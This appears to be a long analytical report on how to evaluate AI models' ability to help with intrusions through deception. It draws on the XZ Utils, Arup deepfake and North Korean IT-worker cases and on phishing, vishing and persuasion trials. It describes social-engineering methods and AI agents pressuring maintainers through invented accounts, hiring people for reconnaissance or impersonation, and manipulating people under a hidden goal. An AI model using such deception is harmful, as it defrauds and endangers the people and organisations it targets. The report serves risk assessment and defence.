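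The deception itself also depended on programming. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) credits Jia Tan with more than 500 code changes across several projects. Most of Jia Tan's significant contributions to XZ Utils are still in the project, according to *Beneath the Mask* (2025), presumably because they were useful. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) concludes that this behaviour remains hard to distinguish from that of an enthusiastic genuine contributor. Jia Tan did genuine work for most of the operation, and sending bad code would have made Collin's trust much harder to gain.

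The supporting accounts needed far less skill, because complaining about delays on a mailing list takes only plausible text. An AI agent also tried to pressure another project's maintainer through invented accounts in July 2026. A single human step can thus combine work that any fluent writer could do with work that only a programmer could do, and the assessor should mark the two separately. The attackers could have avoided the programming by bribing an existing maintainer, which Lins and colleagues think may become the cheaper option.

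### The Arup payment fraud, January 2024

Sometimes the deceived person also carries out the harmful act. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The message concerned a secret transaction, the South China Morning Post reports. The employee then joined a video conference with what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues, and over about a week made 15 transfers to five bank accounts.

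The people on the call were deepfakes, synthetic video and audio that imitate real people. According to Fortune (2024), the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside, and the company lost HK$200 million (US$25.6 million). The company had already lost the money when police received a report on 29 January (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

The fraudsters had to learn who could authorise payments, make the fake message and video, convince the employee, and collect the money. Only the employee or someone with similar authority could make the transfers without breaking into a system, and he made them with his normal permissions. Arup said that none of its internal systems were compromised.

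The fraud still took some technical work, because somebody had to produce the deepfakes and open or control the five accounts. But neither task required finding a software flaw, stealing a password or moving through a network. A model that failed every hacking exercise could therefore have helped with this fraud, provided that it or its user had access to the deepfake tools and the accounts. Verizon's breach count can also miss this kind of loss.

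### What a failed hacking test is worth

Deception replaces a technical skill when it lets the intruder skip the step that required the skill. It complements a technical skill when the attack needs both and each makes the other more useful. A test showing that a model lacks the skill can therefore be strong evidence that it can't carry out the second kind of attack, but almost irrelevant to the first.

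The M&S intruders got in by deception, so a model's inability to exploit internet-facing software shows little about whether it could have got into M&S. Evidence that it can't operate inside a network would be much more useful, because someone still had to do that work. That evidence has to come from tests that start inside the network, because a model that must break in first and fails never attempts the later steps.

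A test that starts inside the network, but gives the model an ordinary account and no staff to talk to, measures only whether it can gain higher permissions by technical means. Scattered Spider gains them partly by contacting employees. To rely on a model's failure at this step, a developer has to show that the model couldn't have persuaded someone to grant the permissions.

In the XZ Utils attack, deception replaced some technical skills and complemented others. A model that couldn't write good code would have struggled both to earn Collin's trust and to build the backdoor, so a robust finding that it lacks programming skill would be strong evidence that it couldn't carry out this attack. A finding that it can't discover vulnerabilities would be much weaker evidence, because Jia Tan didn't have to find an existing flaw in SSH. Becoming a maintainer made it possible to introduce a new one.

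Because an attack can require both technical and social skills, a finding that a model lacks the technical ones can also go out of date more easily. Someone who can write a good backdoor but can't distribute it poses a limited threat, as does someone who can win a maintainer's trust but can't write the backdoor. If a model already has one of these abilities, a modest improvement in the other could make the whole attack possible. A safety argument that relies on a model's weak programming should therefore state how persuasive the model was when tested.

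In the Arup fraud, deception replaced nearly all the technical steps of an intrusion. Failing a hacking test is therefore almost no evidence that a model couldn't help commit such a fraud. A claim that the model can't break into computer systems might be true, but it would give no assurance against a loss like Arup's, because nobody broke into Arup's systems.

These judgements also depend on who the attacker is. A criminal group that already knows how to move through a corporate network might need the model only to make convincing phone calls, so a model with no hacking ability could help it considerably. An unskilled user can't supply the technical skills the model lacks but might find partners who can, as M&S's suspicion that the instigator worked with a ransomware operation suggests. A model acting by itself has to complete the technical steps or get people to do them.

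The assessor should therefore mark the steps separately for each risk model and cross out those the attacker can already do without the model. The developer then has to show that there is at least one remaining step that the model can't supply. If that step is open to both routes, the developer has to rule out both. If no steps remain, the attacker doesn't need the model to succeed, and the assessor should instead ask how much faster, cheaper or more frequent the model would make attacks.

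## Include buildings and insiders

The people who attacked M&S, XZ Utils and Arup could work from anywhere. Other intrusions need someone to enter a guarded building, or someone who already works there. An intruder can have another person do the physical part, so a language model's lack of a body is not a reason to leave these intrusions out.

### Getting past a staffed door

A guard at an entrance has a few seconds to decide whether a stranger belongs there. Nearly everyone who turns up is genuine, and stopping a genuine visitor causes delay and embarrassment. Guards therefore tend to rely on signs such as a badge, a uniform or a confident account of an appointment, all of which an intruder can fake. A guard may also let someone who appears to have authority, such as a police officer, skip the usual checks. The impersonation works as long as the guard doesn't check with the organisation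 that supposedly issued the badge.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, sent out undercover agents who carried fake badges and said they were armed law enforcement officers. According to GAO's *Breaches at Federal Agencies and Airports* (2000), they got into all 19 federal sites and both commercial airports they tried, and nobody challenged their credentials. At 15 of the sites, they reached the entrance to the suite of a cabinet secretary or agency head. At a federal courthouse, guards waved them through the metal detector without screening them and took them to a gun room, where nobody watched them lock up their weapons. Airport staff issued them boarding passes meant for law enforcement officers.

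If every site had the same chance of letting the agents in, that chance would have to be above about 87% for 21 straight successes to have more than a 5% probability. But GAO chose the sites, its testers were professional investigators, and they posed as people who are exempt from screening. Someone posing as a cleaner or courier might have done worse.

The tests also took place before the attacks of September 2001, after which one would expect guards to be more careful. Yet GAO (2002) found that its agents could enter four federal office buildings in Atlanta in February and March 2002, bypass the metal detectors and X-ray machines, and move around unchallenged day and evening. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Security Fails Tests in Atlanta*, one investigator obtained a guard's after-hours access code and two security badges, one of which allowed him to carry a firearm.

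More recent official tests mostly don't measure how people respond to an invented role. GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) tested bag searches, and contract guards found a baton, pepper spray or bladed tool in an investigator's bag in 14 of 27 attempts. GAO's 2026 tests at medical facilities for veterans come closer. Government Executive (2026) reports that investigators entered nonpublic areas, including offices and a blood draw lab, at 8 of 16 facilities. But hospitals let the public in, so these results are weak evidence about a data centre or a government laboratory. The best official figures on false authority are therefore about 25 years old.

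An intruder can also build trust slowly. In March 2007 a thief stole 120,000 carats of diamonds, worth about $28 million, from safe deposit boxes at an ABN Amro bank in Antwerp. The New York Sun's *Belgian Diamond Heist*, an Associated Press report, describes a man who had been a customer for a year under the name Carlos Hector Flomenbaum, using a stolen Argentine passport. He posed as a successful businessman, befriended the staff and brought them chocolates, according to The Independent, and became one of several trusted traders with access to the vault. Prosecutors told Rapaport, a diamond-trade publication, that he was the last visitor on Friday 2 March and the first on Monday 5 March.

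Trust got the diamond thief into the bank's vault, but he still had to open the boxes. Schneier, in *Social Engineering Diamond Theft*, quotes an industry spokesman who said that the thief used his charm to get the original keys and then copied them. The bank confirmed very little, and IDEX Online reported that police were investigating whether he had inside help. The staff's affection for him may therefore explain less than the newspapers suggested. National Geographic later listed him among the thieves who got away.

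An unprepared accomplice might manage to look like a police officer for a few minutes, as GAO's agents had to. Turning up in person for a year, as the Antwerp thief had to, takes a committed accomplice.

### Deceived, bribed and planted insiders

An insider already has access, either to the building or through a company login. Some insiders are deceived, like whoever reset the account for the Co-op's intruders, while others act knowingly.

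In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer support agents. Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) says the agents used their access to support systems to copy customers' account data. They took no passwords, private keys or funds. The data included names, addresses, images of identity documents and account balances. It covered less than 1% of the customers who traded in a given month, according to a Coinbase statement quoted in Security Affairs' *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt*. Weiss and Roberts (2025), in Fortune, put the number of victims in the tens of thousands.

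The criminals wanted the data so they could pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over cryptocurrency. The bribe made this deception easier because a caller who knows a customer's balance sounds genuine. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep quiet. The company refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions. Fortune (2025) reported that Coinbase expected the breach to cost $180 million to $400 million, including reimbursements to customers.

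The bribes may have been small. Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the technology industry, cites reports that the support agents earned less than $5,000 a year. Bribery takes less persuasive skill than deception in one respect, because the insider doesn't have to believe anything false. But the briber has to find people who have access and need money, make the offer without anyone reporting it, and pay them.

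North Korea has planted insiders on a large scale by getting its own IT workers hired remotely under other people's names. The US Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, from April 2026, describes one operation that ran from about 2021 to October 2024. The operation used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies. It earned over $5 million for the North Korean government and cost the companies at least $3 million in legal fees, repairs and other damage. One worker had access to the files of a Californian defence contractor for over two months and took data that was subject to US export controls.

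The employers believed that their new staff lived in the United States, so they posted company laptops to American addresses. Accomplices there hosted the laptops in their homes, in what investigators call laptop farms. They kept the laptops running and attached devices that let the real workers control the laptops from abroad. One organiser supervised at least five hosts, who together held hundreds of computers. The court sentenced him to nine years in prison and one of the hosts to nearly eight.

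The schemes have continued. In August 2026, Alger (2026) reported in *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* that a North Korean IT worker had got a job at a US federal agency. On 13 October, the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, searches of more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and the seizure of about 187 devices, in cases that affected over 70 US companies.

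Most planted workers seem to be after the salary, but some use their position to steal. According to a Georgia indictment that the Justice Department described in June 2025, one man joined a blockchain company in about December 2020 and allegedly took around $740,000 in March 2022 by altering the company's code. Another joined a Serbian company in May 2021 and allegedly took about $175,000 in February 2022. Both waited until their employers had given them projects with access to the money. The second man had also recommended a third North Korean, whom the Serbian company hired. These are allegations, and the defendants remained at large.

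Deceived, bribed and planted insiders demand different things of the intruder:

| Insider | Knows about the intrusion? | What the intruder needs | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived | No | A believable request to the right person | The person checks the request another way |
| Bribed | Usually | Someone with access and a motive, and a way to pay | Someone reports the offer |
| Planted | Yes | An identity that passes checks, and the skill to do the job | An identity check, or poor work |

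Persuasion tests are mainly evidence about whether a model could deceive an insider. For planted insiders, the relevant evidence is whether a model can do ordinary office work or programming for months without raising suspicion. So if a developer reports that a model writes software well but can't find security flaws, that is some reason to worry about planted insiders, even though it looks reassuring about hacking.

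### What a model without a body can do

A model can write to a receptionist, telephone a facilities manager, draft a letter of authorisation or prepare a false background for a visitor, but it can't show a guard a badge in person. It could have designed the badges in GAO's tests and handled the thief's correspondence in Antwerp, but a person would still have had to carry the badges and deliver the chocolates.

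Remote work has moved some of these physical checks out of buildings. A new employee who never visits an office receives a laptop by post and meets colleagues on video, where software can alter a face. The FBI warned in January 2025 that North Korean workers had used AI and face-swapping in video interviews. However, Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped the FBI, as saying that without a US presence the workers couldn't receive employers' hardware, defeat location-based fraud controls or pass identity verification.

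They solved the problem of physical presence by paying people. The FBI says that they increasingly pay Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews, verify identities and ship packages, and that they look for people under financial stress. In the case that ended with the April 2026 sentences, the American accomplices received nearly $700,000 out of more than $5 million, which is about 14%, or less than $7,000 for each company. The organisers could afford this, but they were people with a government behind them, and one accomplice flew to China to meet them. A model acting alone would have to find the money and win the accomplices' cooperation from a distance.

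The evidence from 2026 of AI agents directing people to do physical tasks is thin. Most of it concerns RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 and lets agents advertise jobs and pay the people who do them. Semafor cites a report that an agent helping to run a convention noticed supplies were low and paid a person to deliver beer.

For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 advertisements visible on the site on 20 February. Of these, 99 (32.7%) came through interfaces meant for software, and the median pay across the site was $25 per worker. Two researchers independently labelled the advertisements that looked like abuse. Twelve were for reconnaissance or verification, at a median of $10, and four were for posing as another person, at a median of $60 an hour. Seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 advertisements with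 one false alarm, but the site had no such screening.

An advertisement that arrives through a software interface doesn't show that an AI system decided to post it, because a person can use the same interface. The site labelled the poster as human in all 99 cases, but the researchers consider that label unreliable. They point to one account that looked like a coding assistant handing out subtasks and another that requested an urgent delivery, but they can't rule out a person behind either.

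Workers seem to have completed few of the jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar describe 295 advertisements as wholly or partly filled, but their own breakdown makes sense only if 295 is the number of places filled, about 2.4% of the 12,049 on offer. Of the 37 advertisements marked as completed, 35 show no worker. Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, describes a $40 parcel collection that attracted 30 applicants but remained undone. The company has since claimed on the website of its investor, Y Combinator, that it runs live deployments such as a laundromat managed by AI. Nobody independent seems to have examined that claim.

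*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) goes further than this evidence allows when it argues that an agent gains all the physical capabilities of a human being by hiring people. A hired stranger can refuse, ask questions, do the job badly or call the police. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) is more careful, calling this kind of hiring an emerging marketplace interface while accepting that an agent can buy physical presence or access that depends on a person's identity.

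How much a hired stranger can help an agent depends on how much the stranger has to know. Workers on RentAHuman see the task but not its purpose, so an agent could have an unsuspecting worker photograph a building or deliver a parcel. But a worker who has to give a guard a false name knows that something is wrong, so the agent needs either a willing criminal or a second deception that makes the lie seem legitimate, such as a claim that the visit is an authorised security test. None of the cases above shows an agent getting a person past a guard in this way.

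### Which physical assumptions a claim may keep

An inability claim can assume without argument that a language model can't itself walk through a door, show a guard its face, carry out a hard drive or plug a device into a machine. The assumption fails if someone connects the model to a robot, and it doesn't cover electronic locks, which a model might open by technical means.

The developer also has to justify the assumption that nobody will carry out the physical steps for the model. That assumption is false if the risk model involves misuse, because the user can carry them out. The useful evidence in that case is how much the model improves the user's cover story, paperwork or choice of target. GAO's results suggest that a competent impostor may need little of that help at a badly guarded site. The model would then add little to the risk, but the risk would still be high.

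If the concern is a model acting on its own, the developer can argue that it has no money, no way of contacting strangers or too little time to recruit anyone. This argument is reasonable for a model confined to an isolated test. It is much weaker for an agent with an email account, a payment method and weeks to work. The poor results on RentAHuman in its first month don't make the argument stronger, since they reflect the newness of the website as much as the limits of AI agents. A model without a committed accomplice still seems unable to carry out anything like the Antwerp theft, which took a year of personal visits, but nobody has tested this.

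A developer that relies on a target's physical isolation also needs to account for employees. A remote hacker can't directly reach a computer with no internet connection, but an employee who uses it could be bribed, or tricked by someone posing as a manager, into copying a file. The developer would have to show that no single employee could do the damage, for example because two people must approve each transfer and confirm the request through a separate channel.

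A developer also cannot assume that an employer would notice a planted worker at the interview. A July 2026 alert from agencies in 11 countries, as summarised by Pindrop, which sells tools for detecting such fraud, lists in-person interviews as a stronger check but warns that stand-ins may attend interviews or even meet employers face to face. A claim that relies on guards needs covert tests in which someone arrives in a false role, because a guard who finds every knife in a bag may still admit a visitor with a fake badge.

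## Measure what a model can get people to do

Breach counts and past intrusions show what human intruders have done. To find out whether a model could also deceive people, an evaluator has to let it try, count how many people do what it asks, and compare that with how many comply with another message or caller. Relatively few researchers have done this with recipients who did not know they were being tested. Others have measured something easier, such as whether people find a message suspicious or change their opinion after a chat.

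### Choose an outcome close to access

The usual measure of success for a phishing email is a click, because clicks are easy to record. Each recipient gets a link with a unique address, and a server logs who opened it. Some organisations' security software opens links automatically to check them, so evaluators have to remove those visits from the count.

A click alone often gives an intruder nothing. If the intruder wants a login, the recipient must also type a username and password into the fake page, and those details must get the intruder past any further check. The chance that a message produces usable access is therefore a product:

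P(access) = P(click) × P(credentials entered, given a click) × P(credentials work, given that they were entered)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of recipients click, 30% of those enter a password, and 20% of those passwords let the intruder in. The intruder gets in through 3% of recipients, about a seventeenth of the click rate. Two models with equal click rates could also differ widely in the later steps, for example if only one can answer a recipient who writes back with doubts.

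Evaluators can measure these later steps without doing harm. A test page can record that someone typed into the password field without storing what they typed, and a harmless program can report that someone ran it. To test whether a model can get people to part with money, a study can pay participants a bonus and let them decide what to do with it. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested whether a model chatting with people could get them to follow a link or run code. Running code is closer to what an intruder wants than following a link, since malicious code can provide a foothold directly.

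### Give the model a control and an expert to beat

A click rate means little by itself, because it depends on who received the message and what they expected. Evaluators therefore need a control message to find out how many people would click on something unskilled. They also need messages written by human experts to find out whether the model adds anything to what a competent criminal could already do.

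The best-known trial with both comparisons is Heiding, Lermen and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). They recruited 101 people, mostly through university flyers and mailing lists, and randomly assigned each to one of four kinds of email. For the AI emails, a tool built on GPT-4o searched the web for information about each person and wrote a profile, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote the message. In one of the two AI groups, a human could correct the profile or the text before the email went out.

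| Email | How far it was tailored | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control, adapted from existing spam | Slightly | 12% |
| Written by human experts | To the group | 54% |
| Written and sent by AI | To the individual | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | To the individual | 56% |

The control was weak. Heiding and colleagues started from spam in their own inboxes and toned it down until email programs stopped blocking it. The AI emails did better than this control, but that shows only that they were better than ordinary spam.

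The comparison with the experts is harder to interpret because the experts wrote a single message for their whole group, while the AI tool wrote a separate one for each person. About 40% of those who explained their reaction to an AI email said that the personal details had made them trust it, compared with about 20% in the expert group. An expert who researched each recipient might have beaten the AI. Heiding and colleagues tried this kind of work on four people and needed about 34 minutes for each, whereas the automated process cost roughly four cents per email.

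The trial therefore shows that cheap automated emails got as many clicks as a good group email from an expert, not that the model wrote as well as an expert with the same information. This still refutes a claim that the model can't write effective phishing emails, because such a claim is false if the model succeeds at a worrying rate, however well experts do.

The emails also asked recipients to do very little. They invited students and researchers to look at a suitable opportunity, and the link led to a survey. Reading about an opportunity is reasonable, and Heiding and colleagues didn't test how many people would have gone on to enter a password.

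### Recruit enough people for the comparison that matters

Heiding and colleagues calculated that they needed 100 to 125 participants, assuming a large effect. That was enough to tell a good phishing email from a bad one, but far too few to tell a good one from a slightly better one. For two success rates p and q, the standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

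The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the gap between 12% and 54% takes about 16 people per group, and the trial had about 25. Detecting a gap between 54% and 64% would take about 375 per group. When 54% of 26 people click, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%. So although the model and the experts scored the same, either could be considerably better than the other.

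Trials need to be larger still when few people respond. An evaluator would need about 1,600 employees per group to detect that a model had doubled the 1.4% median response rate in Verizon's company simulations.

An inability claim needs a different calculation, because the developer hopes to see no successes. If none of n people falls for the model's messages, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 100 people, that is 3%, which is above the median in Verizon's simulations.

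Inactive recipients also distort the rates. Only 60 of the 101 participants in the trial showed any activity, so Heiding and colleagues suggest that true susceptibility may be higher. But they counted clicking on the phishing email as activity, so dividing the clicks by 60 would exaggerate the rate. A better denominator is the number of people who opened a neutral message sent to everyone beforehand.

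### Deceive participants without misleading yourself

People who know they are about to receive phishing emails will look out for them, so evaluators have to hide part of the purpose. Heiding and colleagues told participants to expect targeted marketing emails based on their background information. A university ethics board had reviewed the plan, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards.

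Any cover story can change the result. People who expect emails about their field may be more likely to click on one, which could have inflated the 54% click rate. But volunteers for a study about email may examine everything they receive. Employers can avoid both problems by testing their own staff during normal work. These workers probably resemble an intruder's targets better than students taking part for a gift card, and they click much less often, so the 54% may not hold for a company.

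In a study closer to this setting, Weinz and colleagues sent employees of three real organisations simulated phishing messages, some written by a language model and others conventional (cited in Heiding and Lermen, 2025, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*).

In their own trial, they recruited 108 older volunteers through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, told them that the study was about behaviour with emails, and sent each of them one to three AI-written messages. Twelve people (11%) clicked on a link and immediately saw a page explaining the study. With a sample this small, the plausible range for the true rate is about 6% to 18%.

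The trial had no control email or human-written email, so it can't show whether the AI emails worked better than ordinary scams. Heiding and Lermen call the twelve people "compromised", but the trial recorded only that they opened a link. The researchers suspect that the results understate the danger, since volunteers who received several messages within a few days may have been unusually careful.

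The results by model are even less certain. Meta's models succeeded with 8 of 91 emails, xAI's Grok with 3 of 83 and Anthropic's Claude with 1 of 22, while 40 emails from DeepSeek and 33 from OpenAI's GPT produced no clicks. (These counts add up to 269 emails, one more than the reported total.) At 95% confidence, the true success rates of the DeepSeek and GPT models could still be as high as 7% and 9%, several times the median in Verizon's simulations, so these results don't show that the two can't phish older people. The emails also used different templates, so the differences may come from the stories as much as from the models.

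### Ratings are a poor substitute for behaviour

Some researchers ask people to judge phishing emails instead of sending them any. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used this design because testing the messages on the people they targeted would have raised serious ethical concerns. One group of participants rated three spearphishing emails written by a language model, and another rated three real ones from a database of reported attacks. Each group also saw two harmless emails. For *SpearBot* (2024), 20 people with a background in cybersecurity answered a questionnaire about 45 emails, including whether they thought a machine had written each one.

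These ratings may help to compare the quality of writing, but they are weak evidence of what a recipient would do. A person asked to judge emails pays more attention than one clearing an inbox between meetings, and so may spot a fake that the busier person would act on. Someone may also find an email believable and still ignore it. Whether a message seems machine-written matters even less, since many genuine company emails are automated.

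### Voice calls to people playing a role

In the best-documented test of an AI voice caller, people gave away fictitious passwords. For *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built a system that turned a person's speech into text, passed it to a version of GPT-4, and read the model's reply aloud in a synthetic voice. They recruited 240 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, to play the secretary of an invented company. Each participant received a sheet of public and sensitive information about the company, and the system then called them three times.

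Two of the callers had harmless purposes and wanted only public information. The third tried to obtain the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's username and password, or the secretary's social security number. Participants did not know that any of the callers were automated. The researchers ran the experiment in four waves of 60 people and gave each successive wave stronger instructions about protecting information. The counts in the table are derived from the failures they list for each wave.

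| Instructions to the participant | Gave any sensitive item | Gave the username and password, when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Act professionally | 46 of 60 | 14 of 20 |
| Don't disclose sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 | 8 of 20 |
| The same, with examples such as passwords | 23 of 60 | 7 of 20 |
| The company has already suffered attacks by phone | 20 of 60 | 6 of 20 |

Overall, 124 of the 240 participants (52%) gave away something sensitive. The instructions made a large difference, but a third still complied after the strongest warning. The researchers ran the waves one after another instead of randomly assigning people to a level of warning, so some of the decline could reflect differences between the groups. Of the 20 people asked for a password after the strongest warning, 6 gave it, which is compatible with a true rate of about 15% to 52%.

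The refusals are useful evidence about defences. Of the 116 people who didn't give the information, 48 put the caller off, for example by offering to pass the request to a colleague or suggesting an email to the company. The system then usually hung up. A patient intruder might have followed up, or used the colleague's name in a later call, so some of these failures could have begun a longer deception. Longer calls were slightly less successful.

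Several features of the test may have raised the success rate. The password on the participants' sheet protected nothing, so they had nothing to lose by giving it away. They were playing someone whose task was to help callers. Only people who had agreed in advance to take part in studies involving deception could join, and of the 1,099 who started or reserved a place, 298 completed the experiment. Other features may have lowered the success rate. The system had little information about its targets beyond their names, and it often interrupted people who were spelling out a password. The researchers warn against applying their percentages to the outside world.

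The experiment shows that software available in 2024 could run an entire deceptive phone call, at an estimated cost of $0.50 to $1.16 per success. A developer therefore can't argue that a much newer model is incapable of voice phishing on the grounds that holding a phone conversation is too difficult. The AI system made every call, so the experiment can't show whether a human caller would have done better or worse.

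### Why simulated victims are weak evidence

Another way to avoid the ethical problems is to have a language model play the victim. The evaluator can then run thousands of conversations overnight and follow each one to the end. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) describes two examples. In SE-VSim, models attempt social engineering over many turns against simulated people, and PhishSim checks whether the simulated victim submitted its credentials. A submitted credential is much closer to access than a click, but in this test it comes from a simulated victim rather than a real person.

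The results depend heavily on which model is attacked. Tan and colleagues tested AI assistants that handle email for their users, which are real targets because companies use them. Six assistants recognised every phishing email from older public collections and complied with none. The researchers then used another model to improve the attacks based on how each assistant responded. On their susceptibility scale, where 1 is the worst result, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus went from 0.12 for unimproved AI-written emails to 0.95 for the improved ones. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed comparatively little. In an evaluation of nine assistants, four caught fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45% of them.

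Other models differ just as much when they all see the same conversation. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 300 conversations about renting a home, 240 of them scams, and asked each model at several points whether the user should continue, verify, receive a warning or stop. The share of scams in which a model intervened ranged from 0% to 96.3%. The models were advising a user, not playing the victim, but an evaluator who used them as victims would face the same problem, because nobody knows which of them, if any, behaves like a payroll clerk.

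A simulated victim can also change how the attacking model behaves. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind found manipulative tactics more often in synthetic dialogues than in conversations with real participants (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 2026). They attribute this to differences in how real and synthetic participants interact.

A model's failure against a simulated victim is not good evidence that it would fail against people. The simulated victim has no colleague to ask and no queue of other callers, and its developer may have trained it to recognise scams. An attacker that has learned to beat it may only have learned its quirks. Simulations can still show whether a model can keep up an invented identity for fifty messages without contradicting itself, and they can help evaluators choose which messages to test on people. A model that can't keep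 up the identity probably can't carry out long pretexting, provided the evaluators tried hard to elicit the ability.

### What general persuasion tests have found

Far more people have taken part in experiments on political and charitable persuasion than in phishing trials. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers, mainly from Oxford and AISI, have since added a follow-up survey.

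In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to research them and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

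The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI systems beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points and members of the public by 8.2. Forty-three of the debaters came back after about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, and still trailed it by 4.1 points.

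The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they gave. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation predicted how persuasive each group was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate.

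The fourth experiment measured the behaviour of 2,888 people. Each chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, or, in the control group, with an AI system about something neutral. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the fundraisers' 6.6 pence.

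In the same experiment, the AI increased the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points more than the fundraisers did. Most of its lead came from larger gifts by people who gave. The share of people who agree is the better figure for judging the risk of intrusion, because a help-desk employee either resets a password or doesn't.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. The fading matters for politics but hardly for an intruder, who needs the target to stay convinced only until the account is reset.

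Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation more broadly. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Participants either read a fixed set of one-sided information cards or talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. In half of the conversations, the researchers also instructed the model to use manipulative tactics. Afterwards, participants could back their view with an action, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

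The model was most effective in finance, followed by public policy and then health. In health, the version without instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. Part of the difference may come from the cards, which worked unusually well in the health studies. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results in one domain did not strongly predict results in the others.

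More manipulation didn't reliably mean more success, either. In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it was told to use them and 8.8% when it wasn't, but the two versions changed people's beliefs and actions about equally. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, though they may not have caused it. Counting manipulative phrases in a transcript therefore doesn't measure whether the deception would work.

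### Does a persuasion score predict a password reset?

If effectiveness doesn't carry over from investment advice to dietary supplements, it may not carry over to deceiving a help desk either. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's own summary of the research, King (2026) adds that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI system's effects on attitudes and actions could be uncorrelated, and conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act politically.

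A password reset differs from these experiments in several ways that matter.

| | Persuasion experiments | Deceiving a help desk |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A typical chat lasts 10 to 14 minutes | A single call, with the option of trying another employee later |
| Identity | The argument matters more than who makes it | Everything depends on a false identity |
| Procedure | The participant decides alone | Company rules may require a check |
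| Wariness | Paid volunteers who agreed to a conversation | Staff who may have had warnings, but whose job is to help callers |

The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments won by supplying a great deal of information quickly, but nobody on a phone call can absorb 300 words in a second. The experiment in which the AI had to write at human speed may be a better guide to voice calls. There the AI only matched coached debaters, though a caller with that much skill would still be worrying if debating skill were what mattered. The researchers note that spoken conversation may also differ from text in other ways, such as the importance of rapport.

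The caller's apparent identity probably matters most. An employee who believes that the caller is a colleague needs no argument to reset their password, because that is ordinary work. The intruders who got into the Co-op answered its security questions, which even a brilliant debater could fail without information about the employee. A model that is mediocre at changing political opinions might therefore do well at this task if it had the right facts and a suitable voice.

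Company procedure can make persuasion almost irrelevant. If an employee must call back on a number already in the company's records, being convincing doesn't help a caller unless they can talk the employee into skipping the rule. The persuasion experiments removed this kind of obstacle. Akbulut and colleagues even stopped participants from leaving the browser window, to keep them from looking up the invented charities they could donate to.

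Employees may be more or less wary than study participants. They may have been trained to resist such calls, and in the voice experiment explicit warnings were associated with far fewer disclosures. But a participant can refuse to give to charity without consequence, while an employee who refuses a genuine colleague leaves that person unable to work and may face a complaint. Employees may also agree more easily because they are risking the company's security rather than their own money.

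A high score on a general persuasion test is therefore a reason to suspect that a model could deceive an employee. A model that beats professional fundraisers can evidently hold a conversation, respond to objections and get people to act, and a developer who claims that it couldn't deceive an employee would have to explain why those skills aren't enough. A low score is weak evidence of inability, because the model may be bad at arguing and good at impersonation. Before using persuasion results in an inability claim, a developer would have to show that models which do badly on persuasion tests also do badly at phishing and pretexting. None of the experiments above tested the same models on both kinds of task.

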